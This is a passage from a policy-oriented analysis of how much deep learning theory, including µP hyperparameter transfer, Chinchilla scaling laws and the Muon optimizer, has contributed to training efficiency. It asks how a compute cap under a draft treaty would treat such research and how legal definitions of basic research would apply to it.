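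The trials together processed more than ten times as many tokens as the final run, but on a network 168 times smaller. The search took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP and the final run about 1.2 × 10^22, assuming six operations per weight per token. The search included 101 trials that diverged. At full size, each could have wasted a large part of a training run.

The resulting model beat the published GPT-3 of the same size on most tests and performed about as well as the 13-billion-weight version. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, it scored 72.0% without worked examples, against 67.4% for the published model of its size and 70.9% for the larger one. It did worse than the same-size model on some other tests, scoring 74.7% against 79.1% on a word-prediction test with several worked examples in the prompt.

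The improvement was worth roughly a doubling of computation, but the experiment cannot establish that better settings explain all of it. Yang and colleagues retrained the original model as a baseline, then discovered that it encoded the positions of words differently. They also had to train the µP model with 32-bit numbers, because with 16-bit numbers some of the slopes rounded to zero and training broke down. The baseline used 16 bits, and they lacked the resources to run it again at 32. The number format would matter under a cap, because the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts operations in 16-bit equivalents whenever that gives the higher total. A 32-bit run would presumably use up its allowance about twice as fast, which would cancel a gain of this size.

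Yang and colleagues also reported limits to their method. Settings that prevent a network from memorising its training data, such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training), do not transfer well, because the right amount depends on how much data there is. They picked by hand the settings for adapting BERT to particular tasks. The small network also had to be at least about 256 units wide and train for about 5,000 steps. The best size for the initial weights did not transfer well between networks of different depth.

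### Extensions to depth, training length and newer designs

Developers make networks deeper as well as wider, so later work has extended µP to depth. Modern networks consist of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running total. In a network with L blocks, a designer can keep the total from growing too large by multiplying each block's output by L^(−α), with α between ½ and 1. Shigida and colleagues describe a disagreement over which α lets learning rates transfer, though no one seems to dispute that 1 does. One group has argued for ½, on the grounds that it lets different layers learn more varied features, although that group's own theory has problems with the kind of blocks that transformers use. Another group found that rates transferred with an α of 1 but not with ½, and a third found that both worked.

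Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, derived a rule for the learning rate, which they say should shrink as L^(−3/2), where L is the network's depth and each transformer block counts as two units. Making a network four times as deep would then divide the learning rate by eight. They based the rule on how far a single step of gradient descent moves the network's internal values at the start of training. In their experiments it held across several types of network, including transformers.

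The best learning rate also depends on how long training lasts, and engineers estimate this dependence by fitting curves to experiments. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports tests on a mixture-of-experts model, a network divided into many parallel parts of which only a few process each token. With µP, the best peak learning rate carried over from one width to another, but it was inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of training steps. Shigida and colleagues found the same cube-root rule for normalized transformers. *Summer-22B* (2026) instead reports a square-root rule for a video model, based on tuning networks of 30 million, 100 million and 1 billion weights. For a run a hundred times longer, the cube-root rule changes the learning rate by a factor of 4.6 and the square-root rule by a factor of 10. A developer who tunes on short runs and extrapolates with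 the wrong rule can therefore get the rate wrong by a factor of about two, even when following µP exactly for width.

µP can also work where the theory gives no reason to expect it. Some recent language models are hybrids of transformers and state-space models, which read text by updating a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. Some operations in these models fall outside the theorems behind µP. Theorists had derived special rules for state-space models to fill this gap. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* compares those rules with plain µP in seven designs. With plain µP, the best learning rate stayed the same at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024 in all seven. With the special rules it shifted in every design that contained a state-space part, and the final loss was 5 to 8% higher. The special rules assume exact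 calculations and a summary that grows with the network, while the standard software approximates the calculations and keeps the summary at a fixed size.

Other researchers have adapted µP to more kinds of training. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via µP* (2025) applies it to diffusion transformers, which turn random noise into images, and *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) uses it to tune a large language model with the Muon optimizer. The original normalized transformer had no learning-rate transfer. The version with corrected learning rates performed about as well as a carefully tuned original, so the search took less compute but the finished model showed little or no improvement.

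### Which developers use it

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several language models whose published training methods include µP or a variant, including models from Cohere and the Falcon team. The evidence for the largest commercial models is indirect. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, which Kosson and colleagues think is probably similar. Configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used µP. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites *Tensor Programs V*, half of whose authors worked at OpenAI. The citation does not prove that OpenAI used the method for GPT-4, but it would be surprising if the company had helped develop the method and then ignored it.

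It is not always clear what counts as using µP. The developers of Falcon-H1, a family of hybrid models with up to 34 billion weights, tuned 35 separate multipliers for different parts of the network. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, they did this to keep training stable and improve performance, not to carry settings from small models to large ones. The same paper reports that most developers of hybrid models still search for settings again at each size, including Nvidia for Nemotron-H, even though settings transferred perfectly under plain µP in the paper's tests of that design.

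Other developers train a range of small models, find the best learning rate for each, and fit a curve to predict the best rate at the size they want. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* cites DeepSeek's first language model, from 2024, as an example. Kalra and Barkeshli describe curve fitting and µP-style rules as the two main approaches in practice. They add that a curve may fail for models outside the range used to fit it, and that a reliable fit requires a search that takes a lot of compute.

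The adoption of µP is evidence that engineers find it useful, but it is little evidence of how much they save. Developers who train a large model with µP do not normally train a second without it for comparison. The Summer-22B developers say their procedure cut search costs substantially compared with tuning at full size, but they give no figure, and few developers would tune a large model at full size anyway.

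### Evidence that other methods work as well

Lavie and colleagues call µP a notable achievement of modern deep learning theory. Experiments at larger scale have been less kind to it. The most direct challenge came in January 2026 from researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two Chinese universities, who compared µP with a fitted curve. For the curve, they trained mixture-of-experts models of 550 million, 1 billion, 2 billion and 3 billion weights at seven learning rates each, on about 120 billion tokens. As *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* reports, the best rate followed

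learning rate = 38.5 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the weights lowers the best rate by 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by 22%. For the transfer method, they tuned the learning rate and initial weight size on a 2-billion-weight model, then applied µP with later extensions for depth, weight decay and training length.

They used both methods to train models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, and the fitted curve gave better results at both sizes. After a final training stage on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-weight model with the fitted rate scored 43.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 42.2% for the µP model. On a Chinese equivalent, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

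They also looked for the problem µP is supposed to solve and did not find it. Giving each part of the network its own best learning rate made almost no difference. In a network with a conventional setup, the attention scores no longer grew sharply with width. The researchers attribute this to QK-norm, a recent addition to many transformers that rescales the queries and keys before the network compares them. When they left QK-norm out of the calculation, the scores grew with width, as Yang and colleagues had seen in 2022. If this explanation is right, engineers have partly removed the need for µP by redesigning the network.

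The study covers only mixture-of-experts models and one type of learning-rate schedule, and its version of µP combined rules from several papers, any of which could be at fault. It also compares how good the settings were, not how much computation it took to find them. If the small models used about an eighth of their weights for each token, as the 4-billion-weight model did, the 28 runs behind the fitted curve would have taken about as much computation as the 12-billion-weight run itself. The transfer search also needed substantial computation, since a single trial on its 2-billion-weight model would have taken about 8% as much as the 12-billion-weight run.

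Kosson and colleagues, who worked at Amazon and the Swiss university EPFL, make a different criticism. They accept that learning rates transfer across width, but think this is mostly because of weight decay. In the usual software, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − η × λ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Updates make the weights larger and decay makes them smaller, until the two balance. After that, each update changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(η × λ).

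When a network becomes 16 times as wide, µP divides the learning rate η by 16. If the weight decay λ stays the same, each update becomes a quarter as large relative to the weights once they have settled into balance. Independent weight decay cancels this reduction by also multiplying λ by 16, which keeps η × λ, and therefore the relative size of the updates, the same. Yet when Kosson and colleagues trained language models of up to about a billion weights on 20 billion tokens, learning rates transferred well only with independent weight decay.

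Their measurements suggest why. If updates are as strongly aligned with their inputs as µP assumes, an update of a given relative size has a larger effect in a wider network. This larger effect appeared at the start of training, but updates of the same relative size soon had about the same effect in narrow and wide networks, so there was no reason to keep making them smaller in wide ones. µP's lower learning rates helped only early on, when they acted like a longer warmup, the opening stage in which the learning rate is raised gradually from a low value. A stronger warmup without µP's scaling gave most of the same benefit.

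*Tensor Programs V* had advised using the same weight decay strength at every width. In the usual software, this produces the form of weight decay that transfers poorly in long runs. Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of µP Learning Rate Transfer*, had already found that under the usual form of weight decay, the best learning rate for the smallest model was not the best for larger ones. Independent weight decay did not always solve the problem, since at one fixed strength the best learning rate still shifted between sizes, possibly because the larger models were unstable.

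A third group of results supports simpler changes, such as the constant embedding learning rate that Kalra and Barkeshli singled out. Kosson and colleagues also cite 2024 work in which Everett and others kept the conventional initial weights and attention but scaled the learning rate separately for each layer, which worked as well as µP or better.

These results weaken the case for µP more than the case for hyperparameter transfer. A fitted curve, independent weight decay and separate learning rates for each layer all let a developer tune small models and then train a large one. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that anyone can rewrite a fitted curve as a parametrization by dividing out the trend, so that the best setting stays roughly constant. Some of the alternatives to µP also depend on theory. Everett and colleagues worked out their learning rates by changing µP's assumption about alignment,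 and Kosson and colleagues used a mathematical account of how weights settle under decay. Curve fitting depends on theory least, and a ban on theory would have left it available, because it needs only a set of training runs and a formula with a few adjustable numbers.

### A worked example under a cap

The MIRI draft counts large-scale hyperparameter searches as training runs, but it does not specify whether a search and the final run count toward the same compute limit. If each trial counted separately, a developer could run ten trials at the full limit of 10^24 FLOP each, provided inspectors approved each one. Hyperparameter transfer would then save money and chip time but would not allow a larger final run.

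If the search and the final run instead share a single computation allowance of 10^24, a developer who makes k full-size trials and keeps the best model has 10^24 ÷ k for each. A developer whose small trials use a fraction t of the final run's computation has 10^24 ÷ (1 + t) for the final run. The table converts these amounts into model sizes, assuming 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computation efficiently. The 20% for the fitted curve is only an illustration.

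| How the developer chooses settings | FLOP for the final model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ten full-size trials | 1.0 × 10^23 | 29 billion |
| Three full-size trials | 3.3 × 10^23 | 53 billion |
| Fitted curve, with a search at 20% of the final run | 8.3 × 10^23 | 83 billion |
| Transfer, with a search at 7% of the final run | 9.3 × 10^23 | 88 billion |
| No search, settings from earlier models | 1.0 × 10^24 | 91 billion |

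Hyperparameter transfer gives the final run 9.3 times as much computation as tuning with ten full-size trials does. If methods improve threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, this equals about two years of progress.

But hardly anyone would tune a model of this size with ten full-size trials. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* describes a systematic search that would use nearly 30% of the computation DeepSeek used to train its 671-billion-weight model, even though the search is for a much smaller model. Yang and colleagues wrote that tuning models the size of GPT-3 was not feasible at all without their method. Before µP, developers guessed the hyperparameters for such models from smaller ones, with inconsistent results. Today the realistic alternative to transfer is a fitted curve. On the figures in the table, transfer leaves 12% more computation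 for the final run than the curve does, or about five weeks of progress at the same rate. That small advantage would disappear if the curve found a slightly better learning rate, as it did in the January 2026 comparison.

A developer could also skip the search and reuse the settings of an earlier model. Transfer is then worthwhile only if it improves the model more than 7% extra training compute would. The GPT-3 experiment suggests that the improvement could be worth many times that much compute, but the differences in number format and attention make that figure unreliable. The 7% would probably fall for larger models, because the small network used in the search need not grow with the large one. The search for GPT-3's settings took less than a thousandth of 10^24 FLOP. Developers who want to tune for long training runs or new designs may need larger trials than that, but even a search that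 used no compute would let them extend the final run by only 7%.

Transfer could be more useful under the MIRI draft than it is today, because mistakes would have worse consequences. Today a developer whose run becomes unstable can lower the learning rate and carry on. Under the draft, the developer of a monitored run could make only small changes that the Technical Body had approved in advance. Lowering the learning rate might require new permission, and a failed run would have used up part of the allowance. A method that reliably avoids divergence would be valuable even if its settings were no better on average.

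Sharing one allowance would also mean that researchers could no longer tune small networks without approval. At 7%, the search would use about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, well above the 10^22 at which monitoring begins. The 467 trials would average about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP each, roughly what one H100 chip can do in three or four days at half its rated speed. To count the whole search, inspectors would have to find hundreds of these runs and show that they belonged to the same project.

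## Scaling laws, optimizer design and the share of progress owed to theory

The worked example above assumed 20 training tokens per weight, a figure that comes from research on scaling laws. That research has probably saved developers more computation than µP has. Researchers found the figure by training hundreds of models, and they needed almost no explanation of why networks learn.

### Dividing computation between size and data

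Since total FLOP is roughly 6 × weights × tokens, a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger network and more training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, looked for the best balance by training transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights, not counting embeddings. They found that the loss follows power laws. For example, doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by about 0.95 whatever the starting size, as long as there is plenty of data. They concluded that the best network size grows as C^0.73, where C is the total computation, and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the computation should therefore make the network about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In the following years, developers trained most of their very large models, including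 GPT-3 (175 billion weights) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion), on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again the numbers of weights and training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for using a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on limited data. The researchers fitted the constants E, A, B, α and β to the results.

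They also estimated the best split without the formula, in two ways. First, they looked up which of their runs had the lowest loss at each level of computation. Second, they chose nine fixed amounts of computation, trained networks of many sizes with each amount, and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best size. The exponent for network size was 0.50 with the first method, 0.49 with the second and 0.46 with the formula, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. All three of their estimates imply that size and data should grow at about the same rate.

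Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to learning-rate schedules. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run and read off losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high, which overstated the loss that short runs could reach. They had also relied on small models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that Kaplan's team left embeddings out of its count of weights, although embeddings make up much of a small network. Counting weights this way in simulated models of Kaplan's sizes, with losses from Hoffmann's formula, gives an exponent close to 0.73. Correcting these measurement errors took no new theory of learning.

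To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the data. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%, and needed less computation to run because it was smaller.

### An allocation with numbers

At the best split, moving a little computation from size to data or back no longer helps. For the formula above, this happens when

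α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives the best network size:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the original data from a published graph and found that Hoffmann's constants fitted it badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per weight, although Chinchilla used 20. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, and they imply a ratio of about 20.

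With C = 10^24, the cap in the MIRI draft, G is about 0.12 and the exponent on C/6 is 0.513. The table compares the resulting split with the one from Kaplan's rule, with both losses predicted by the corrected formula.

| Rule | Weights | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 1.19 trillion | 139 billion | 0.030 | 0.175 | 2.02 |
| Corrected Chinchilla formula | 96 billion | 1.74 trillion | 0.073 | 0.069 | 1.96 |

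The balanced split could reach a loss of 2.02 with only 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so changing the rule is worth almost eight times the computation at this scale, even though the difference in loss looks small. The estimate depends heavily on the constants, and with Hoffmann's published ones it would be about eighteen times. It also assumes that the developer follows Kaplan's rule exactly. Gopher's developers used more data than the rule recommends, and by the corrected formula a better split would have saved them only about half their computation.

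### The measured law and its explanations

Theory contributed something to this result, because the three-part formula follows a standard statistical breakdown of error. But the two methods that didn't use the formula had already given the right answer, and the formula gave a misleading one because it was badly fitted. Developers changed how they trained models because of the measurements.

Explaining the exponents is a separate project, and it has moved much more slowly. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write that no earlier theory could predict them for any modern language model trained on real text. Their own theory covers the data exponent and uses two measurable properties of a text. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−b). Uncertainty about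 the next token also falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text, approaching a floor as n^(−g). In a sample of P tokens, random noise has a size of about 1/√P, so a network can detect links only up to the distance at which n^(−b) sinks to that level, which is P^(1/(2b)). Putting this distance into the formula for uncertainty gives

loss above the floor ∝ P^(−g/(2b))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by AI, g is 0.325 and b is 0.88. The predicted exponent is 0.185, so doubling the data should remove about 12% of the avoidable loss. The predicted exponent for a set of Wikipedia articles is 0.141. The losses of small transformers trained on each dataset fell at about the predicted rates.

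This is an impressive match for a theory with no adjustable constants, but the experiments covered links across only a few tens of tokens, while current models handle hundreds of thousands. Other theorists disagree about where the power laws come from. Lavie and colleagues say the leading hypothesis is that they reflect patterns in the data, but Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments in which power laws appeared without any obvious power-law structure in the data.

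None of these explanations seems to have changed how companies train models. Developers had been using measured exponents for six years when Cagnetta and colleagues derived one. Theory could still change training, because Cagnetta and colleagues also raise the possibility that some undiscovered design learns faster from data than their theory allows for transformers. Convolutional networks, an older design used mainly for images, already do so on some artificial data. If someone found such a design for language, an explanation of scaling would have led to a large gain in capability.

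### What recent work has revised

The 20-to-1 ratio has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) that the original paper's figures for model size differed by up to 15.2% from what a standard formula gives for the same networks, but correcting them hardly changed the ratio. The fitting methods have proved less reliable. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) shows that the parabola method is biased even on perfect artificial data. For Meta's Llama 3, the bias made the recommended network too small, an error equivalent to 6.5% of the training budget, though the wasted computation would have cost only about $1.4 million.

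The formula itself is also in doubt, because it treats model size and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found in data from hundreds of runs that increasing both together lowers the loss more than their separate effects would suggest. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, which partly restores the form that Kaplan and colleagues had used. This cut the average error in predicting much larger runs from 5.2% to 0.7% on one of their two datasets, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other. They report that, at the scale of the largest models, the best ratio of tokens to weights can differ a hundredfold between the two formulas. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that the choice of formula affects the recommended model size.

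Fitting the new formula also takes fewer experiments. Videau and colleagues could do it using only small models and short runs, which took 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP on their larger dataset instead of 5.0 × 10^22. Even if inspectors under the MIRI draft added all those runs together, the total would be about half the monitoring threshold.

Developers have deliberately moved away from the ratio. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what the ratio recommends. Training a smaller network for longer takes more computation to reach the same loss, but the network then needs less computation each time someone uses it. The formula is still useful for this choice because it predicts how much extra computation the training will take.

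### From the spectral condition to Muon

The case that theory came first is stronger for Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024. The theory behind it concerns the spectral norm of a weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch the list of numbers it receives. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, the 2023 paper by Yang, Simon and Bernstein that restated µP, requires the spectral norms of a square hidden layer and of each update to it to stay roughly constant as the network widens.

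This condition limits an update's strongest effect but leaves open what the update should do otherwise. Any matrix can be broken down into separate directions, each with its own strength, and the slopes that training produces usually have a few strong directions and many weak ones. For a given spectral norm, the update that lowers the loss fastest, to a first approximation, has equal strength in every direction. Muon makes such updates. It keeps a running average of the slopes for each matrix, scales it so that no strength exceeds 1, and then changes every strength s to

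3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

five times in a row. Strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 all end up at about 0.7. The program can do this with ordinary matrix multiplication, without working out the directions, which would be slow.

According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that Muon was about twice as efficient as Adam when model size and data were well balanced. *Muon* (2025) found that the optimizer reached any given loss with 48 to 52% of the FLOP needed by AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several large Chinese models whose developers adopted Muon, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. A twofold efficiency gain equals about seven and a half months of progress at the threefold annual rate that the MIRI drafters cite, much more than the advantage of hyperparameter transfer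 over a fitted curve.

A later comparison, *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), was less favorable to Muon. It paired Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image classifiers. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs when both used the same amount of data. But AdamW was ahead on language when measured by training time, because the standard Muon program spent more than half of the time on the optimizer's own calculations. Muon was also harder to tune. On average, the settings tried were 13.7% worse than the best one for Muon, and 7.5% worse for AdamW.

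The time penalty probably matters less for large models. For a square matrix of width n, Muon's five rounds take about 30n³ operations, while training on a batch of B tokens takes about 6n²B. Muon therefore increases the number of operations by a fraction of about 5n/B, which is about 1% at width 8,192 with a batch of 4 million tokens. In any case, a cap on FLOP would limit operations rather than hours, so the comparison at equal data is more relevant.

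There is further reason to doubt that AdamW always had settings as good as Muon's. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that researchers long believed plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. Better settings for AdamW could likewise remove part of Muon's advantage.

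The dates suggest that theory led to Muon. Bernstein, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on the spectral condition, published an analysis with Laker Newhouse in 2024 that connected equal-strength updates to the spectral norm. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* cites that analysis and Jordan's work as sources of the method. But Muon had another precursor in Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018 that makes the same kind of update if its running averages are switched off, so someone could have arrived at Muon without the 2023 paper.

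Engineers also dropped the theory's rule about width, though they kept the idea of equal strengths. The *Muon* study multiplies each update by 0.2√n so that its entries are about as large as AdamW's and the usual settings still work. At a fixed learning rate, this makes the update's spectral norm grow as √n, which violates the condition.

### Theory that changed little, and gains that needed none

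Much of deep learning theory has had no comparable effect. Generalisation bounds, for example, are guarantees about how much worse a network will do on new examples than on its training data. In a typical classical bound, the gap in error rate is at most about √(capacity ÷ number of examples), where capacity measures how many different patterns the network could fit and is at least roughly proportional to the number of weights. For a network with 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images, this gives √50, or about 700 percentage points, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Later theorists have proved tighter bounds, but engineers still judge a network by testing it on examples it has not seen.

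Some classical theory would have misled engineers who followed it. Lavie and colleagues explain that statisticians used to recommend a model just complex enough for its data, since a larger one would fit the noise. They show why this advice can fail by fitting a curve to noisy points with more and more terms. The error on new points is worst when there are as many terms as points, and it falls again as more terms are added. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the smallest coefficients that fit the data, and these tend to describe a smooth curve. Classical optimization theory also suggested that training would get stuck in poor solutions, which mostly did not happen. In both cases engineers had already built networks that worked, and theorists then explained why. Some basic design questions are still unanswered. For example, Lavie and colleagues say that theory makes no firm prediction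 about how deep a network should be.

It can take years to find out whether a theory belongs in this group. In 2019 the neural tangent kernel might have seemed to belong, since it describes networks that learn no features. A year later, Yang and Hu developed µP while working on that defect.

The largest gain on record came from the design of the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 as a translation system. They argued that it could process all the words of a sentence in parallel and link distant words directly, and they supported this with translation scores. Its main advantage turned out to be how its performance grew with computation, but they had no theory of this. Theory played a small part in details such as dividing attention scores by √d, which they justified with a calculation.

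Better data has also contributed a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of seven published recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest collection to the newest improved models as much as using 12 times the computation, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest improved them as much as using 3.7 times. Making both changes was equivalent to only about 15 times the computation, so the two gains overlap. Most of the improvement in data came from collecting more web pages and filtering them better, which researchers can do by trying a filter and testing the resulting model. Patel and Han caution that filtering may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from poorer text.

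### How much progress theory could account for

Estimates of total progress are very uncertain. The MIRI drafters took their threefold annual rate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Using the published results of hundreds of models, that study estimated that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post, collects estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year and gives a best guess of about tenfold, which includes training after the pretraining stage.

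Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with older methods to find out where the gains came from. They could account for less than a hundredfold improvement at small scale, even with generous allowances for data and other changes they had not tested. They propose that the most important innovations help more as training runs get larger. To test this, they compared the transformer with the LSTM, an earlier design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. On their fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

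They extend the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimate a total gain of 3,360 times. Because the individual gains multiply, the table gives each one's share of the logarithm of the total. The last column is a rough judgment based on the histories above and is not part of their study.

| Change | Gain | Share | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% | Design and trial |
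| From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% | Measurement |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% | Mixed |

The total is uncertain because the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude in computation. If the difference between the two designs' exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The older figure for the transformer is also unsettled, since the MIRI drafters cite the 2024 study for a gain of 7.2 times and Gundlach and colleagues cite it for 60. The finding that progress was concentrated in a few changes is more secure than the estimated size of any of them.

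If large gains do depend on scale, a cap on computation would also slow algorithmic progress, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, so there would be less need to restrict research. But they add that innovations that depend on scale are hard to recognize in small experiments. A theory that correctly predicted which small-scale ideas would work at large scale could therefore become more valuable under a cap than it is now.

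None of these studies measures theory's share of progress, because none sorts innovations by how people found them. The table gives only a rough upper limit. If theory gets no credit for the transformer or for Chinchilla's split, it accounts for at most 12% of the gain on this scale, and probably much less, since the 12% includes many changes that engineers found by trial and error. If fitted scaling laws count as theory, because they predict how networks perform, the limit rises to 28%. The difference depends mostly on how one defines theory, which anyone drafting an exemption would also have to decide.

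The limit leaves out several things that theory may have improved. The figures stop in 2023, before Muon. Gundlach and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for every design they compared, as Patel and Han did for nearly all of theirs, so savings from a method like µP, which reduces the computation needed for tuning, would not show up in either study. Gains from separate changes also cannot simply be added to the total. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' tests, improvements that should have multiplied to 21.7 times gave only 7.9 times together. Patel and Han argue that research on models was valuable mainly because it made larger runs possible, by stopping training from breaking down as networks grew. Researchers who count only the computation that successful runs needed give little credit to theory that helps prevent such failures.

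## How existing law defines basic research

A drafter who wanted to exempt theory could start from the definitions of knowledge-seeking research that statisticians, export-control officials and European legislators have already written. Several of their rules exempt such research from restrictions. Some of the definitions depend on the researcher's aim, some on whether the researcher intends to publish, and some on how people will use the finished product. None depends on how much a result would reduce the cost of training, so whether they would exempt µP has little to do with the reasons for a ban.

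### Definitions based on the researcher's aim

The most widely used definitions come from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a guide for governments that compile statistics on research. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published such definitions for more than half a century, and the 2015 edition is the one it still presents on its website. The manual divides research and development into three types:

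- Basic research is "experimental or theoretical work undertaken primarily to acquire new knowledge" about what underlies observable facts and phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view".
- Applied research is also an original search for new knowledge, but with "a specific, practical aim or objective" as its main direction.
- Experimental development is "systematic work, drawing on knowledge gained from research and practical experience", which adds to that knowledge and aims at new or improved products and processes.

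In one of the manual's examples, a chemist who studies a class of polymer-forming reactions under various conditions is doing basic research. Trying to optimise one of those reactions to make a polymer with particular properties is applied research, and scaling up the optimised process is experimental development. By analogy, Yang and Hu were doing basic research in 2020 when they worked out how networks behave as they widen. *Tensor Programs V* would be mostly applied research, and its software package would be experimental development. But the 2020 paper already contained the µP scaling rule, so an exemption for basic research would have permitted the central idea and restricted the later paper that adapted it to Adam and tested it.

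The OECD sorts projects mainly by the expected use of their results. It also asks how soon a project is likely to produce something people can apply, and how wide the range of possible applications is. The answers conflict for µP. Engineers had a usable recipe within about two years, which suggests applied research, but the recipe works for many kinds of network, which suggests basic research. Under a ban, this breadth would be a reason for concern, because a rule that improves the training of most networks also improves the training of the most dangerous ones.

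The manual also has a category called oriented basic research, which researchers carry out expecting it to help solve recognised problems. Its example is research on energy-saving technologies, which can count as basic if it has a clear direction but no specific use in view. A theorist could make the same claim about research on training methods that save computation. An exemption that copied the OECD's definition might therefore protect some research whose declared goal was efficiency, which Article VIII of the MIRI draft was written to restrict.

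The OECD acknowledges that the three types of R&D are rarely clearly distinct and that the same staff sometimes do all of them. This overlap is tolerable in statistics, where a misclassified project slightly distorts a table, but under a ban the same mistake could make someone criminally liable.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) uses a similar definition to limit export controls. Forty-two countries use the arrangement to coordinate their controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. The controls cover technology as well as objects, but do not apply to "basic scientific research". The list defines this as experimental or theoretical work undertaken "principally to acquire new knowledge of the fundamental principles" behind phenomena or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards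 a specific practical aim or objective".

This wording is slightly looser than the OECD's, because it allows a practical aim as long as that aim is secondary. The list defines "development" to include every stage before serial production, even "design research". µP is not on the list, but if a ban borrowed these terms, an official could plausibly call a new training rule either basic research or design research.

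Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement updated their lists in December 2025, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The November 2025 version of the EU's list, which draws on Wassenaar's, still includes the exemption for basic scientific research (EU, 2025).

### Research with two aims

In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the American political scientist Donald Stokes explained why definitions of this kind fail. He argued that policymakers since the Second World War had wrongly placed all research on a single line, with understanding at one end and practical use at the other. He instead asked separately whether research aims at fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it. Niels Bohr sought only understanding in his work on the structure of the atom, Thomas Edison sought only use in his work on electric lighting, and Louis Pasteur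 sought both. Pasteur's studies of fermentation explained what microbes do and helped manufacturers whose alcohol was spoiling.

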